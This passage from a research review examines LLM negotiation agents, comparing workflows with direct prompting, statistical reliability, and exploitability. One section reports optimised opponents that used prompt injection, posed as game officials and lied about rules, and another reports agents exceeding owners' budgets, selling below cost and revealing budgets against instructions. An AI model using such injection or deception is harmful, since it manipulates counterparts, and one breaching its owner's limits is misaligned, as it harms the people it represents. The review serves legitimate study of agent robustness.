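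This assumes that the owners know which role their agent will have. A developer who releases a bargaining agent may not know, since the same agent could be Alice in one negotiation and Bob in the next. Averaging over the roles gives the payoffs for that situation. Each number in the table is the average score of the agent named first in the column heading:

| Model | Workflow against workflow | Workflow against direct | Direct against workflow | Direct against direct |
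|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 6.05 | 5.29 | 6.48 | 5.56 |
| GPT-4o | 6.09 | 3.90 | 5.97 | 3.59 |
| Opus | 6.16 | 4.83 | 5.20 | 2.85 |

The dilemma returns for Sonnet, because an owner earns more with direct prompting whether the opponent uses the workflow (6.48 versus 6.05) or not (5.56 versus 5.29). Both owners therefore choose direct prompting and earn 5.56 each, although each would earn 6.05 if both used the workflow. So Hua and colleagues' conclusion about Sonnet holds when owners choose one method for both roles, but not when they choose separately for each role. Hua and colleagues suggest that repeated play or enforceable agreements could make mutual use of the workflow stable.

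For the other two models, the role-by-role payoffs are:

| Who uses the workflow | GPT-4o: Alice's score | GPT-4o: Bob's score | Opus: Alice's score | Opus: Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.93 | 6.25 | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| Only Alice | 3.66 | 6.18 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| Only Bob | 5.75 | 4.14 | 4.86 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 2.80 | 4.38 | 2.68 | 3.02 |

With Opus, the workflow is the better choice for each player whatever the other does, and always by more than 0.9 points. Both players use it in the only equilibrium. (In the published summary, the cell in which neither Opus agent uses the workflow repeats GPT-4o's numbers. Correcting it, as here, makes the case for the workflow stronger.)

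With GPT-4o, Alice always does better with the workflow, but Bob does better with it only if Alice uses it too. When Alice uses direct prompting, Bob earns 4.14 points with the workflow and 4.38 without it. This contradicts Hua and colleagues' claim that the workflow is dominant for both players. The only equilibrium is still for both to use it, because Bob can predict that Alice will use the workflow, and he then earns 6.25 points with it and 6.18 without it.

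That last choice matters much more to Alice than to Bob. He gains only 0.07 points by using the workflow, but her score rises from 3.66 to 5.93 when he does. The equilibrium is therefore a weak guarantee for Alice, even if every number in the table is exactly right, because Bob's owner might decide that 0.07 points don't justify the additional model calls.

### How firm are the numbers?

The numbers are unlikely to be exactly right. Each cell summarises 44 negotiations, and Hua and colleagues report no error bars. An average gap of 0.07 points is a total of only about 3 points across 44 negotiations. If one negotiation had failed instead of giving Bob 6 points, his average would have been 0.14 lower. That would be enough to reverse his choice in both the GPT-4o game and the Sonnet game, where he prefers the workflow by 0.13 points.

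A rough calculation shows how large the gaps would have to be. Suppose that an agent's score has a standard deviation of 2 points from one negotiation to the next, which is probably too low for agents that often earn nothing. The standard error, or typical chance error, of a 44-case average is then 2/√44, about 0.3 points. For the difference between two such averages it is about 0.43, if we treat the runs as independent. These are some of the gaps that decide the adoption games:

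| Comparison | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's Bob, when Alice uses the workflow | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Sonnet's Bob, when Alice uses direct prompting | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o's Alice, when Bob uses the workflow | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Sonnet's Alice, when Bob uses the workflow | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| Sonnet's Alice, when Bob uses direct prompting | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Opus's Alice, when Bob uses direct prompting | 2.41 | 5.7 |

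None of the gaps for Sonnet reaches the two standard errors that researchers usually want before ruling out chance, so it is unclear whether its adoption game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, or a game in which only Bob adopts the workflow, or something else. The large benefit for Opus is much less likely to be due to chance. The same is true of the finding that a directly prompted GPT-4o agent earns more when its opponent uses the workflow, since the increase was 1.80 points for Bob and 2.95 for Alice.

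All the methods faced the same 44 cases, so comparing them case by case could reduce chance error, but adding more cases would help most. Under the same assumptions, detecting Sonnet's gap of 0.46 would take about 150 negotiations per cell. Detecting GPT-4o's gap of 0.07 would take about 6,500, and it would be more sensible to conclude that a gap that small hardly matters to Bob.

The 2025 workshop paper *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, shows how to report this uncertainty. They had nine language-model variants and several simpler programs divide items that each side valued differently, and built a game in which the owners choose which agent to send. They then used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results and recalculating the estimates to see how much the estimates varied. Bootstrapping Hua and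 colleagues' 44 cases would show how often each adoption game kept the same equilibrium across the new samples.

Smithline and colleagues also gave the owners more options. One of the simpler programs played a rigid, tough strategy that exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. An adoption game with only two methods can't reveal this kind of problem. Mutual use of the workflow might be an equilibrium when direct prompting is the only alternative, but not when owners can also choose a tough bargainer.

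### Different models on each side

Hua and colleagues' adoption games also assume that both owners use the same model. In practice, one owner might use Sonnet with the workflow while the other uses GPT-4o without it. With three models and two methods, each owner has six options, so the full game has 36 cells. The experiments covered 12 of these, and we can't reliably infer the other 24 from them.

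The missing cells could look quite different. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games with more than 30 models, including a game about allocating items. More capable models increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker opponents. A workflow that gives a strong model's opponent an extra point might therefore make a weak model lose considerably more than a point. Tewolde and colleagues built tables like this for social dilemmas, with each player choosing which model to send, but did not include a workflow as an option.

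Nobody seems to have published a replication of the mixed-play experiment. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the improvement from Hua and colleagues' workflows but does not repeat the test with a workflow on only one side. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) replicates a different benchmark, in which several parties negotiate over several issues. That benchmark's default prompts tell agents to cooperate and put reaching a deal first, much as Hua and colleagues' workflow does, but an experimenter can make individual agents greedy or have them try to prevent a deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* warns, based on such work, that negotiation results can change with the model and the test configuration.

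In Hua and colleagues' data, the temperature change mentioned earlier moved directly prompted GPT-4o's score by about 0.35 points per agent, five times the gap that determines whether GPT-4o's Bob should use the workflow.

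## How exploitable are agents in other games, with or without a workflow?

Opponents have exploited agents with and without a workflow. In the board game Welfare Diplomacy, agents with a workflow disarmed and then failed to respond when a neighbour attacked. In simple economic games, directly prompted models accepted deals worse than no deal once researchers had optimised the opponent's prompt for profit. No published experiment seems to have tested the same model with and without a workflow against the same optimised opponent, so it is not clear which method is safer.

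### Disarming in Welfare Diplomacy

In ordinary Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, using armies and fleets. The first to hold 18 centres wins, so players can cooperate only for a while. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the rules so that everyone could gain from peace. Their game lasts a fixed number of years, nobody wins outright, and each winter every player receives

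welfare points = supply centres − military units.

A player who has five centres and three armies in winter earns 2 points, but would earn 5 without the armies. The best peaceful plan is to share out the centres in the first year and then disband every unit, which gives six players 5 points a year and the seventh 4.

But undefended centres are easy to take. A player who keeps five units for four years loses 20 points. If the player captures ten centres with those units and then disbands the units, the extra centres earn 30 points over the last three years.

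Mukobi and colleagues had language models play through a workflow. In each round of messages, an agent went through these steps:

1. Code assembled a prompt containing the rules, the board, the orders from the last three turns, summaries of earlier messages and the current turn's messages in full.
2. The model reasoned in private.
3. It listed the orders it intended to give its units.
4. It wrote messages to the other players.

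The models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, are now obsolete, but the game is still in use. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) describes four-year games with five rounds of messages per phase.

Each model first played five ten-year games against copies of itself. Mukobi and colleagues scored these games by multiplying the seven players' average points per year and taking the seventh root. This score is zero if any player ends up with nothing, so it is high only when everyone does fairly well. The best peaceful plan scores about 4.8. GPT-4 did best of the models. It and Claude 2.0 scored higher than a program that moved at random, but many of the others did not.

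### One attacker was enough

Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two of the players with exploiters. Each began as an ordinary GPT-4 agent with the workflow. Once the other players had a combined ten or fewer units, or after three years, control switched to a program that other researchers had trained to play ordinary Diplomacy without messages, so it was good at conquest. When the exploiter had captured more than ten centres, or two years remained, the GPT-4 agent took over again to disarm and collect points. Mukobi and colleagues had first tried prompting language models to attack, but that worked much less well.

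They estimated exploitability as

E = max<sub>C</sub> min<sub>i in C</sub> [u<sub>i</sub>(C exploits) − u<sub>i</sub>(nobody exploits)].

Here C is the country or pair of countries that exploits the rest, and u<sub>i</sub> is country i's average points per year. With one exploiter, E is the largest gain among the five countries the researchers tried. With two exploiters, E is the gain of the less successful partner in the best of five pairs.

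A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but scored lower, because they had to share the centres and the score counts only the smaller of their two gains. The lower score therefore doesn't mean the victims were better off.

The size of the gains is uncertain because the researchers played only one game for each country or pair. Picking the largest of five such results favours lucky games, so it tends to exaggerate what this exploiter could gain. But a better exploiter might have gained more.

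### Why peace needs a credible response

Disarming was not a mistake in itself. Mukobi and colleagues proved that on a simplified map with at least six players, it can be a Nash equilibrium for everyone to disarm in the same year. This requires the others to respond to any attack by taking the attacker's centres, so that nobody gains by attacking. Disarming earlier gives everyone more points but leaves more time for someone to rearm, so the players have to be able to organise a response. The exception is when everyone disarms two years before the end, because an attacker can then seize enough centres to gain before the others have time to retaliate.

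The agents in the full game disarmed without being ready to respond to an attack. In one game, the exploiter, playing Germany, captured one of England's home centres, but the agent playing England still reasoned in private that Germany was "upholding non-aggression pacts". France had one unit left and had seen Germany build three, but it did not rearm or try to organise a defence. Austria noted Germany's aggression and disbanded its last unit anyway. In another game, Russia captured all of Turkey's centres, but the agent playing Turkey kept describing its strategy as successful.

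An attacker risks little against such agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an agent that resists exploitation stops cooperating when it sees evidence that the other side is uncooperative. Tit-for-tat does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Doing so is harder in Welfare Diplomacy, because a player without an army can't retaliate alone. It has to recognise the danger while it can still rebuild or find allies.

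Mukobi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the prompt, eleven elements in all. They ran most of these tests on Claude Instant 1.2, a small model, to save money. Some removals raised the welfare score, perhaps because a shorter prompt was less confusing, but every version scored below random play. Other removals led to more conflict or more invalid output. When they repeated some of the removals with GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, welfare stayed the same or fell.

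These tests did not measure exploitability, so they can't show whether a particular part of the workflow made the agents easier to attack. A better clue comes from ordinary Diplomacy, where GPT-4 used the same workflow without the welfare rules. One agent planned to play along with Germany while preparing a possible surprise attack. Another described a move as creating a demilitarised zone when the move attacked the neighbour who had asked for one. Reasoning in private before giving orders therefore did not make GPT-4 trusting in every game. The welfare rules and the goal of collecting welfare points probably did more to make it trusting.

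### Are directly prompted agents safer?

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested six models without a workflow. Each model's prompt explained the rules, its role and the format for its actions, and told it to maximise its own payoff. The opponent was always GPT-5.2. It started with the same kind of prompt, which an automatic search then improved:

1. Write several variations of the opponent's current prompts.
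2. Have the opponent play the target with each variation, and record its average profit.
3. Keep the most profitable prompts and start again.

The search selected prompts by profit alone, without a list of known tricks or anyone judging the messages. With the researchers' settings, it tried at most about 60 prompts against each target in each game. The researchers then compared the original and optimised opponents over 20 new games each.

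In this version of ultimatum bargaining, two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 points. Each has a private cost of 30, so a player's surplus is its share minus 30. If they make no deal, both get 0. The two surpluses in any deal add up to 40, so an opponent with a surplus above 40 leaves the target with less than it would get by refusing.

| Target | Opponent's surplus before optimisation | Opponent's surplus after | Target's surplus after |
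|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before optimisation, the opponent got about half of the available surplus. After optimisation, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points out of 100 in every game and lost 25 points each time. The results from before optimisation alone might have suggested that all six models bargained well.

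GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other targets, but the deals it accepted were nearly as bad as those of Qwen3-32B. It was the only target that kept the opponent's average below 40, but that average includes games without a deal. The two averages in its row add up to 26 instead of 40, which is what 13 deals in 20 games would produce. In those 13 deals, the opponent must have averaged about 60 points and GPT-5.2 about −20. The opponent was also GPT-5.2, so the attacker did not need to be a stronger model than its target.

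The opponent's profit rose against every target in the other three games too. In the trading game, a good costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. In the public project game, two players must contribute 100 between them to fund a project worth 70 to each. In the auction, the item is worth 30 to both bidders, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The ranges cover the six targets:

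| Game | Opponent's surplus before | Opponent's surplus after | Target loses if opponent earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 17.9–29.1 | 36.8–60.3 | 40 |
| Public project | 14.5–21.0 | 30.0–70.0 | 40 |
| Auction | 4.5–14.5 | 16.8–29.2 | – |

In the trading game, the opponent averaged more than 40 against five of the six targets. In the project game, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 every time for a project worth 70 to it. In the auction, the same model let the opponent win an item worth 30 for less than 1 point on average.

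The optimised opponents often used familiar bargaining tactics. They opened with extreme offers, invented deadlines, claimed limits they did not have and probed for the lowest acceptable price. In the auction, some proposed that both sides bid low, but then bid higher themselves. Others posed as officials running the game, made false claims about the rules or the scoring, or threatened penalties for continuing to bargain.

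Wang and colleagues give examples from all four games of prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message in the hope that a model will obey them. They also label several groups of tactics as prompt injection, although they say the opponents did not rely mainly on it. The losses therefore show a mixture of poor bargaining and poor security, because a model that knew how to bargain could still lose if it followed its opponent's instructions.

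Directly prompted agents can therefore be exploited. But these results do not show that a workflow would have done better, since no target had one. They also show that we can learn little about how exploitable an agent is by testing it against an ordinary opponent, and Hua and colleagues' mixed play in Deal or No Deal was such a test.

An exploiter can also succeed without preparing for a particular target. According to *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model trained on economic rewards captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. It also did well against stronger opponents that it had not met in training.

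### Rules learned from lost games

Wang and colleagues also used the lost games to improve the targets. They collected games in which the target ended with a negative surplus or, for auctions, the opponent earned at least 25. They gave these records to the target model, had it summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the start of its prompt, changing nothing else. The rules don't prescribe a sequence of steps, so this is still closer to direct prompting than to a workflow.

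These are the results for ultimatum bargaining against the same optimised opponent:

| Target | Surplus without rules | Surplus with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

The targets' average surplus also became positive in trade and in the public project game, and the opponent no longer earned 25 or more in any auction. This is a large improvement for a few lines of text. But an even split in ultimatum bargaining would give each side 20 points, and none of the targets reached 10. A positive average may also include many refusals, which are worth 0. Refusing is much better than losing 25 points, but it isn't evidence of good bargaining.

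The test also kept the opponent fixed while the target changed. Rules based on one opponent's tricks might fail when the search finds different ones. Wang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that in preliminary tests the improved targets still did well against newly optimised opponents in most settings. A minority of cases needed further rounds, in which both sides adapted again. They report no games between the improved targets and ordinary opponents, so it is unclear whether the rules made the targets refuse reasonable offers.

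Training can also leave agents exploitable. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) measures how exploitable two models were before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training against three groups of opponents. Supervised fine-tuning made the agents more exploitable in most of the configurations tested, and further training partly reversed this. In one negotiation game, Qwen's exploitability score (lower is better) rose from 1.5 to 2 after fine-tuning, then fell to 0 after further training. Gemma 4's rose from 0 to 3, then fell only to 2.

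### Measuring exploitability against an equilibrium

Testing an agent against an optimised opponent gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. In games simple enough to solve, researchers can instead compare the agent's play with the equilibrium. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (ICLR 2026) compares language-model agents' results with calculated equilibria in auctions, markets and public goods games, and also tests the agents against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents conceded too much, gave way under pressure and let the first number mentioned influence them (anchoring). *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also reports strong anchoring in frontier models, and argues that increasing model size alone does not eliminate it.

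Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured the opponent's gain in a game where predictable players lose. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row must choose Top exactly half the time, so that Column earns 1.5 on average whichever move it makes. The possible payoff of 8 makes Top tempting for Row, but it doesn't change this probability because it doesn't affect Column's payoffs. If Row plays Top more than half the time, Column can profit by playing Right.

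Foster gave this game to six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they reasoned before answering, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. Column can play Right against a Row player who chooses Top 96% of the time and earn 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 1.96, which is 31% more than in equilibrium. Human participants in an earlier experiment did no better, with 96% choosing Top.

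Foster read a sample of the replies from games with an enlarged prize. In all 28 sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single move. Extra steps for calculating the equilibrium would not have helped these two models, because they failed at the next step, which was to pick a move at random using those probabilities.

A tool that returns random numbers helped only when the models used it. Haiku used it in nearly every game and Luna in 85% of the games with an enlarged prize. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of those games. To measure what an opponent could gain, Foster used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's best move and the other half to score that move. With the tool available, an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but Foster found no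 clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

In a separate task, Foster told the models which probabilities to use. Without the tool, their choices missed these targets by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. When given the tool, the models used it almost every time, and the average error fell to between 0.9 and 3 points. Foster recommends giving models the tool and, where the right probabilities are known, telling them which to use.

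A workflow could go further by having a solver find the probabilities and code draw the move, so that the model could not skip the draw. This is one of the clearer cases in which a workflow should make an agent less exploitable, because the equilibrium here is known and leaves the opponent nothing to gain. Code can't calculate such a strategy as easily in open-ended bargaining.

### Losses without a deliberate exploiter

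Agents can also lose a lot of money to opponents that weren't optimised to exploit them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and both knew the retail price. The prompts set goals and limits but prescribed no steps for bargaining.

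The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as a strong agent and three others as weak. They compared prices in the 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal at every budget level:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with R1 against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
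| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weak buyers paid about 2% more than a strong buyer would have, while weak sellers received about 9.5% less than a strong seller would have. The second figure is the fall in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings. Profit falls by a larger percentage. If a seller buys a product for 80 and sells it for 100, a 9.5% price cut reduces the profit from 20 to 10.5. The average sale in the baseline was worth about $1.4 million, so the price changes mainly reflect the most expensive products.

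Some agents also broke their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget when the seller asked, although the prompt had told them not to reveal it unless necessary. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less hard. Their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than that of buyers with the smallest budgets, although all had instructions to get the lowest price they could.

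Agents can also earn unequal amounts when they all follow the same steps. In Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to models interpreting the announcements differently. A lone Claude agent among GPT agents earned the same as the others because every agent always ordered the expensive meal. The gaps were also much smaller in games where one player's restraint does not directly benefit the others.

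In supply negotiations between newer models, Liang and Xu found that changing which company's model was the seller shifted the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. The prompt's instruction about how patiently to bargain mattered more, accounting for 90% of the variation in the division that their analysis could explain. Owners can choose this instruction regardless of how much a delay would actually hurt them.

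## Do workflows still help models that reason by themselves?

Written steps seem to add little to a model that already plans, and they can make it worse. When one researcher gave the same set of instructions to an ordinary model and a reasoning model, most of the instructions lowered the reasoning model's scores. In a simulated car sale, two reasoning models got no better deals when they had to plan a trade before each offer. Using code to calculate the offers looks more promising, and code that blocks loss-making deals can protect even a strong model. But no published experiment seems to compare a negotiation workflow with direct prompting on the models of late 2026.

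### The same instructions for two models

Hua and colleagues' workflow barely changed o1's results in games with known payoffs, perhaps because o1 was already taking similar steps. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) compared an ordinary model, GPT-4.1-mini, with a reasoning model, GPT-5-mini. Both answered eight questions about a classic competition problem in which two firms choose locations along a street and then set prices. A firm has to work out which prices would follow before it can choose a location, which requires backward induction. Singh asked each question nine times, in three wordings, and had GPT-5.2 mark the answers out of 10.

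| Added instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (average score) | 6.25 | 6.55 |
| State an analytical framework and commit to it | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Find and resolve contradictions in the reasoning | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| State principles, then make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

Singh suggests that forcing a reasoning model to commit to a framework interferes with the deliberation it already does. On the hardest question, about how to keep a new competitor out of the market, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 4.61 to 3.38 when it had to commit to a framework. The score rose to 5.00 when the model instead worked from principles to predictions to a decision.

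The two models clearly responded differently, but the evidence that any instruction helped GPT-5-mini is weak. A t-test on its eight question averages gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the gain of 0.31. Half of each mark was for the quality of the reasoning, so the judge may also have given higher marks to answers because they were organized into three stages. Neither model had an opponent to respond to.

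### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues tested reasoning models in live bargaining. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these terms, and its utility was the weighted sum. The researchers rescaled utility so that 0 is the agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

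They varied who received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to use it for one's own benefit and never to give anything away for free. With 100 negotiations per condition, copies of Qwen3-235B produced these averages:

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
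| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. With DeepSeek-R1, too, the buyer's utility rose, from 0.640 to 0.710, while the seller's fell from 0.411 to 0.395. The small falls in the sellers' utility could be due to chance, but neither model's sellers gained from the information.

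The averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If we count the failures as 0, the Qwen buyer's gain disappears, because more negotiations failed when the seller was informed. The Qwen seller then does even worse, falling from about 0.39 to 0.31.

The agents had understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' statements about the seller's priorities were correct, including whether the seller wanted more or less of something. To find out what went wrong afterwards, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. Their measure of concession is

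c = Σ<sub>f</sub> max(0, d<sub>f</sub> · Δ<sub>f</sub>).

The sum covers every term f that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. Δ<sub>f</sub> is the change in the agent's offer on that term, and d<sub>f</sub> is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. The measure of own gain is

g = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> sign(θ<sub>k</sub>) · Δ<sub>k</sub>.

This sum covers the K terms that matter most to the agent, and θ<sub>k</sub> is the agent's weight on term k. The sum uses only the sign of each weight, so g is positive when the offer moves in the agent's favour on average across those terms.

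Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a late delivery. It believes the buyer wants a lower price, and it cuts the price by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a concession of 0.2. If it changes nothing else, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1. If the same offer also asks for delivery 0.4 later in return, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.1.

When the Qwen agents made concessions, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. It was lowest for the informed side when only one side had information. DeepSeek sellers also conceded without compensation, although DeepSeek buyers facing informed sellers had a slightly positive own gain. These measures don't count favours that the other side returned in its next offer, but the same problem appears in the final contracts. When the two Qwen agents preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer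 got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

### A template for making trades

An obvious remedy for agents that concede without asking for anything is to make them ask. Cosentino and colleagues gave both sides a template to complete before each offer. Each agent had to name a term to concede and a term to demand in return, then write the trade as "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___".

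Cosentino and colleagues say that the template made individual turns look more strategic. These are the effects on the final deals:

| Model | Priorities known to | Distance from efficiency, without → with template | Combined utility, without → with | No deal, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Neither | 0.084 → 0.095 | 1.100 → 1.081 | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Both | 0.053 → 0.058 | 1.165 → 1.159 | 13% → 20% |
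| DeepSeek-R1 | Neither | 0.109 → 0.120 | 1.066 → 1.057 | 8% → 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 0.074 → 0.066 | 1.128 → 1.143 | 11% → 13% |

(The distance is to the nearest Pareto optimal contract, so lower is better.)

None of the changes in distance is much larger than one standard error. Knowing each other's priorities brought the agents closer to efficient deals, but planning trades did not. The rise in failed negotiations from 13% to 20% may also be chance, since negotiations with no information and no template failed 13% of the time in one of Cosentino and colleagues' experiments and 5% in the other.

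Even without the template, the agents' instructions told them to trade terms they cared less about for ones they cared more about, and the instructions changed as the negotiation went on. The experiment therefore shows that adding the template to this advice had no measurable benefit. A template might do more for agents that had received no advice.

One exchange suggests why the template didn't help. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller, following the same template, replied that it could include accessories but needed the allowance back at $5,000. Each proposal was a reasonable trade, but the seller's left out the higher allowance the buyer had just asked for.

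### Calculating whole offers

Hua and colleagues' bargaining workflow has an agent compare complete divisions of the items, whereas the template has it pick one trade at a time. In a simple game from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Alice and Bob divide 100 units of each of two goods. A unit of the first good is worth 2 points to Alice and 1 to Bob, and these values are reversed for the second. They get 150 points each if they split both goods evenly, but 200 each if each takes all of the good they value more. A program that compares complete divisions finds the better deal immediately.

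The template could find it too, because there is only one sensible trade and repeating it leads to the best division. In the car sale, an agent can pair a term to concede with a term to demand in 90 ways, and the next trade can easily undo the last one, as it did with the allowance. A program could instead list all 810 combinations of the six non-numerical terms and, for each one, look for the best price, delivery date, down payment and trade-in allowance. It would still need good estimates of what the other side wants, but it would take the whole contract into account.

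This difference may not be the main reason that Hua and colleagues' workflow raised scores and the template did not. Most of the workflow's gain for two of their three models probably came from reaching more deals, whereas agents in the template experiment already reached a deal at least 87% of the time without the template. Nobody seems to have tried both methods in the same game.

*Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that calculated offers can compete with recent agents. It describes the agent that won a competition on GLEE, a collection of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. GPT-5.5 revised the agent's code over 725 iterations, using records of the agent's games. In the final version, code calculates every number, and a language model can only choose between legal options that the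 code has prepared or write the accompanying message.

Earlier versions also had a model judge some of the decisions. Its answers matched the code's in all but one case, but the timed model calls took seconds and mostly failed. Fu and colleagues moved these decisions into code, which takes less than a millisecond. The finished agent bargains firmly, asking for 55% of the total in all 63 recorded situations where its opening rule applied.

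Fu and colleagues did not compare their agent with a directly prompted model, so its success does not show that the workflow works better. They write that controlled comparisons are still needed. Some of the agent's advantage may come from fast, reliable code rather than better offers. The workflow also did not replace reasoning, since GPT-5.5 did much of it in advance, when it studied the records and rewrote the rules.

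Estimating what the opponent wants may matter less than calculating a good offer. In *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, the agent's average bargaining score changed by only 0.004 when it used fixed estimates of the opponent's patience instead of updating them. In the persuasion game, the agent scored higher with fixed estimates.

De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, put language models and calculating programs in the same market. Shippers and carriers negotiated freight prices, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. One of the strongest programs, OPT2, chooses the price x that maximises

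P(x) · v(x) + (1 − P(x)) · V.

P(x) is the estimated probability that the other side accepts, v(x) is what the price is worth to the program, and V is the value of continuing to negotiate. OPT2 estimates P(x) by fitting a line to the other side's earlier offers. A second strong program, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2's offers.

Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, each playing both roles, lost 32 of 36 statistical comparisons with these two programs and won none. But the models were fairly old and could run on a single workstation. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged a profit of $1,264 as a shipper, compared with $1,149 for OPT2 and $1,118 for ML2, although this lead could be due to chance. The tournament therefore gives little reason to expect such programs to beat today's strongest models.

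### How much depends on the model?

In several experiments, a better model made more difference than better scaffolding. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports results for buyers and sellers on the same 32 tasks:

| Model | Scaffolding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | No notes on the opponent | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Notes on the opponent's preferences | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Simulated opponent, best of several offers | about 25.9 |
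| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notes on the opponent's preferences | 42.6 |

Going from the weakest to the strongest scaffolding added less than 6 points, while changing the model and leaving the notes in place added 18. The comparison does not show how much Gemini 3.1 Pro gained from taking notes.

In *GENSTRAT*'s four-issue contract negotiation, played by ten models, a model's earnings closely followed its strength across the whole benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But training for the task can matter more than general ability. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 as a seller without special training, while a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 0.588 after reinforcement learning on negotiation. Both closed practically every deal, so the difference must come from the terms they reached.

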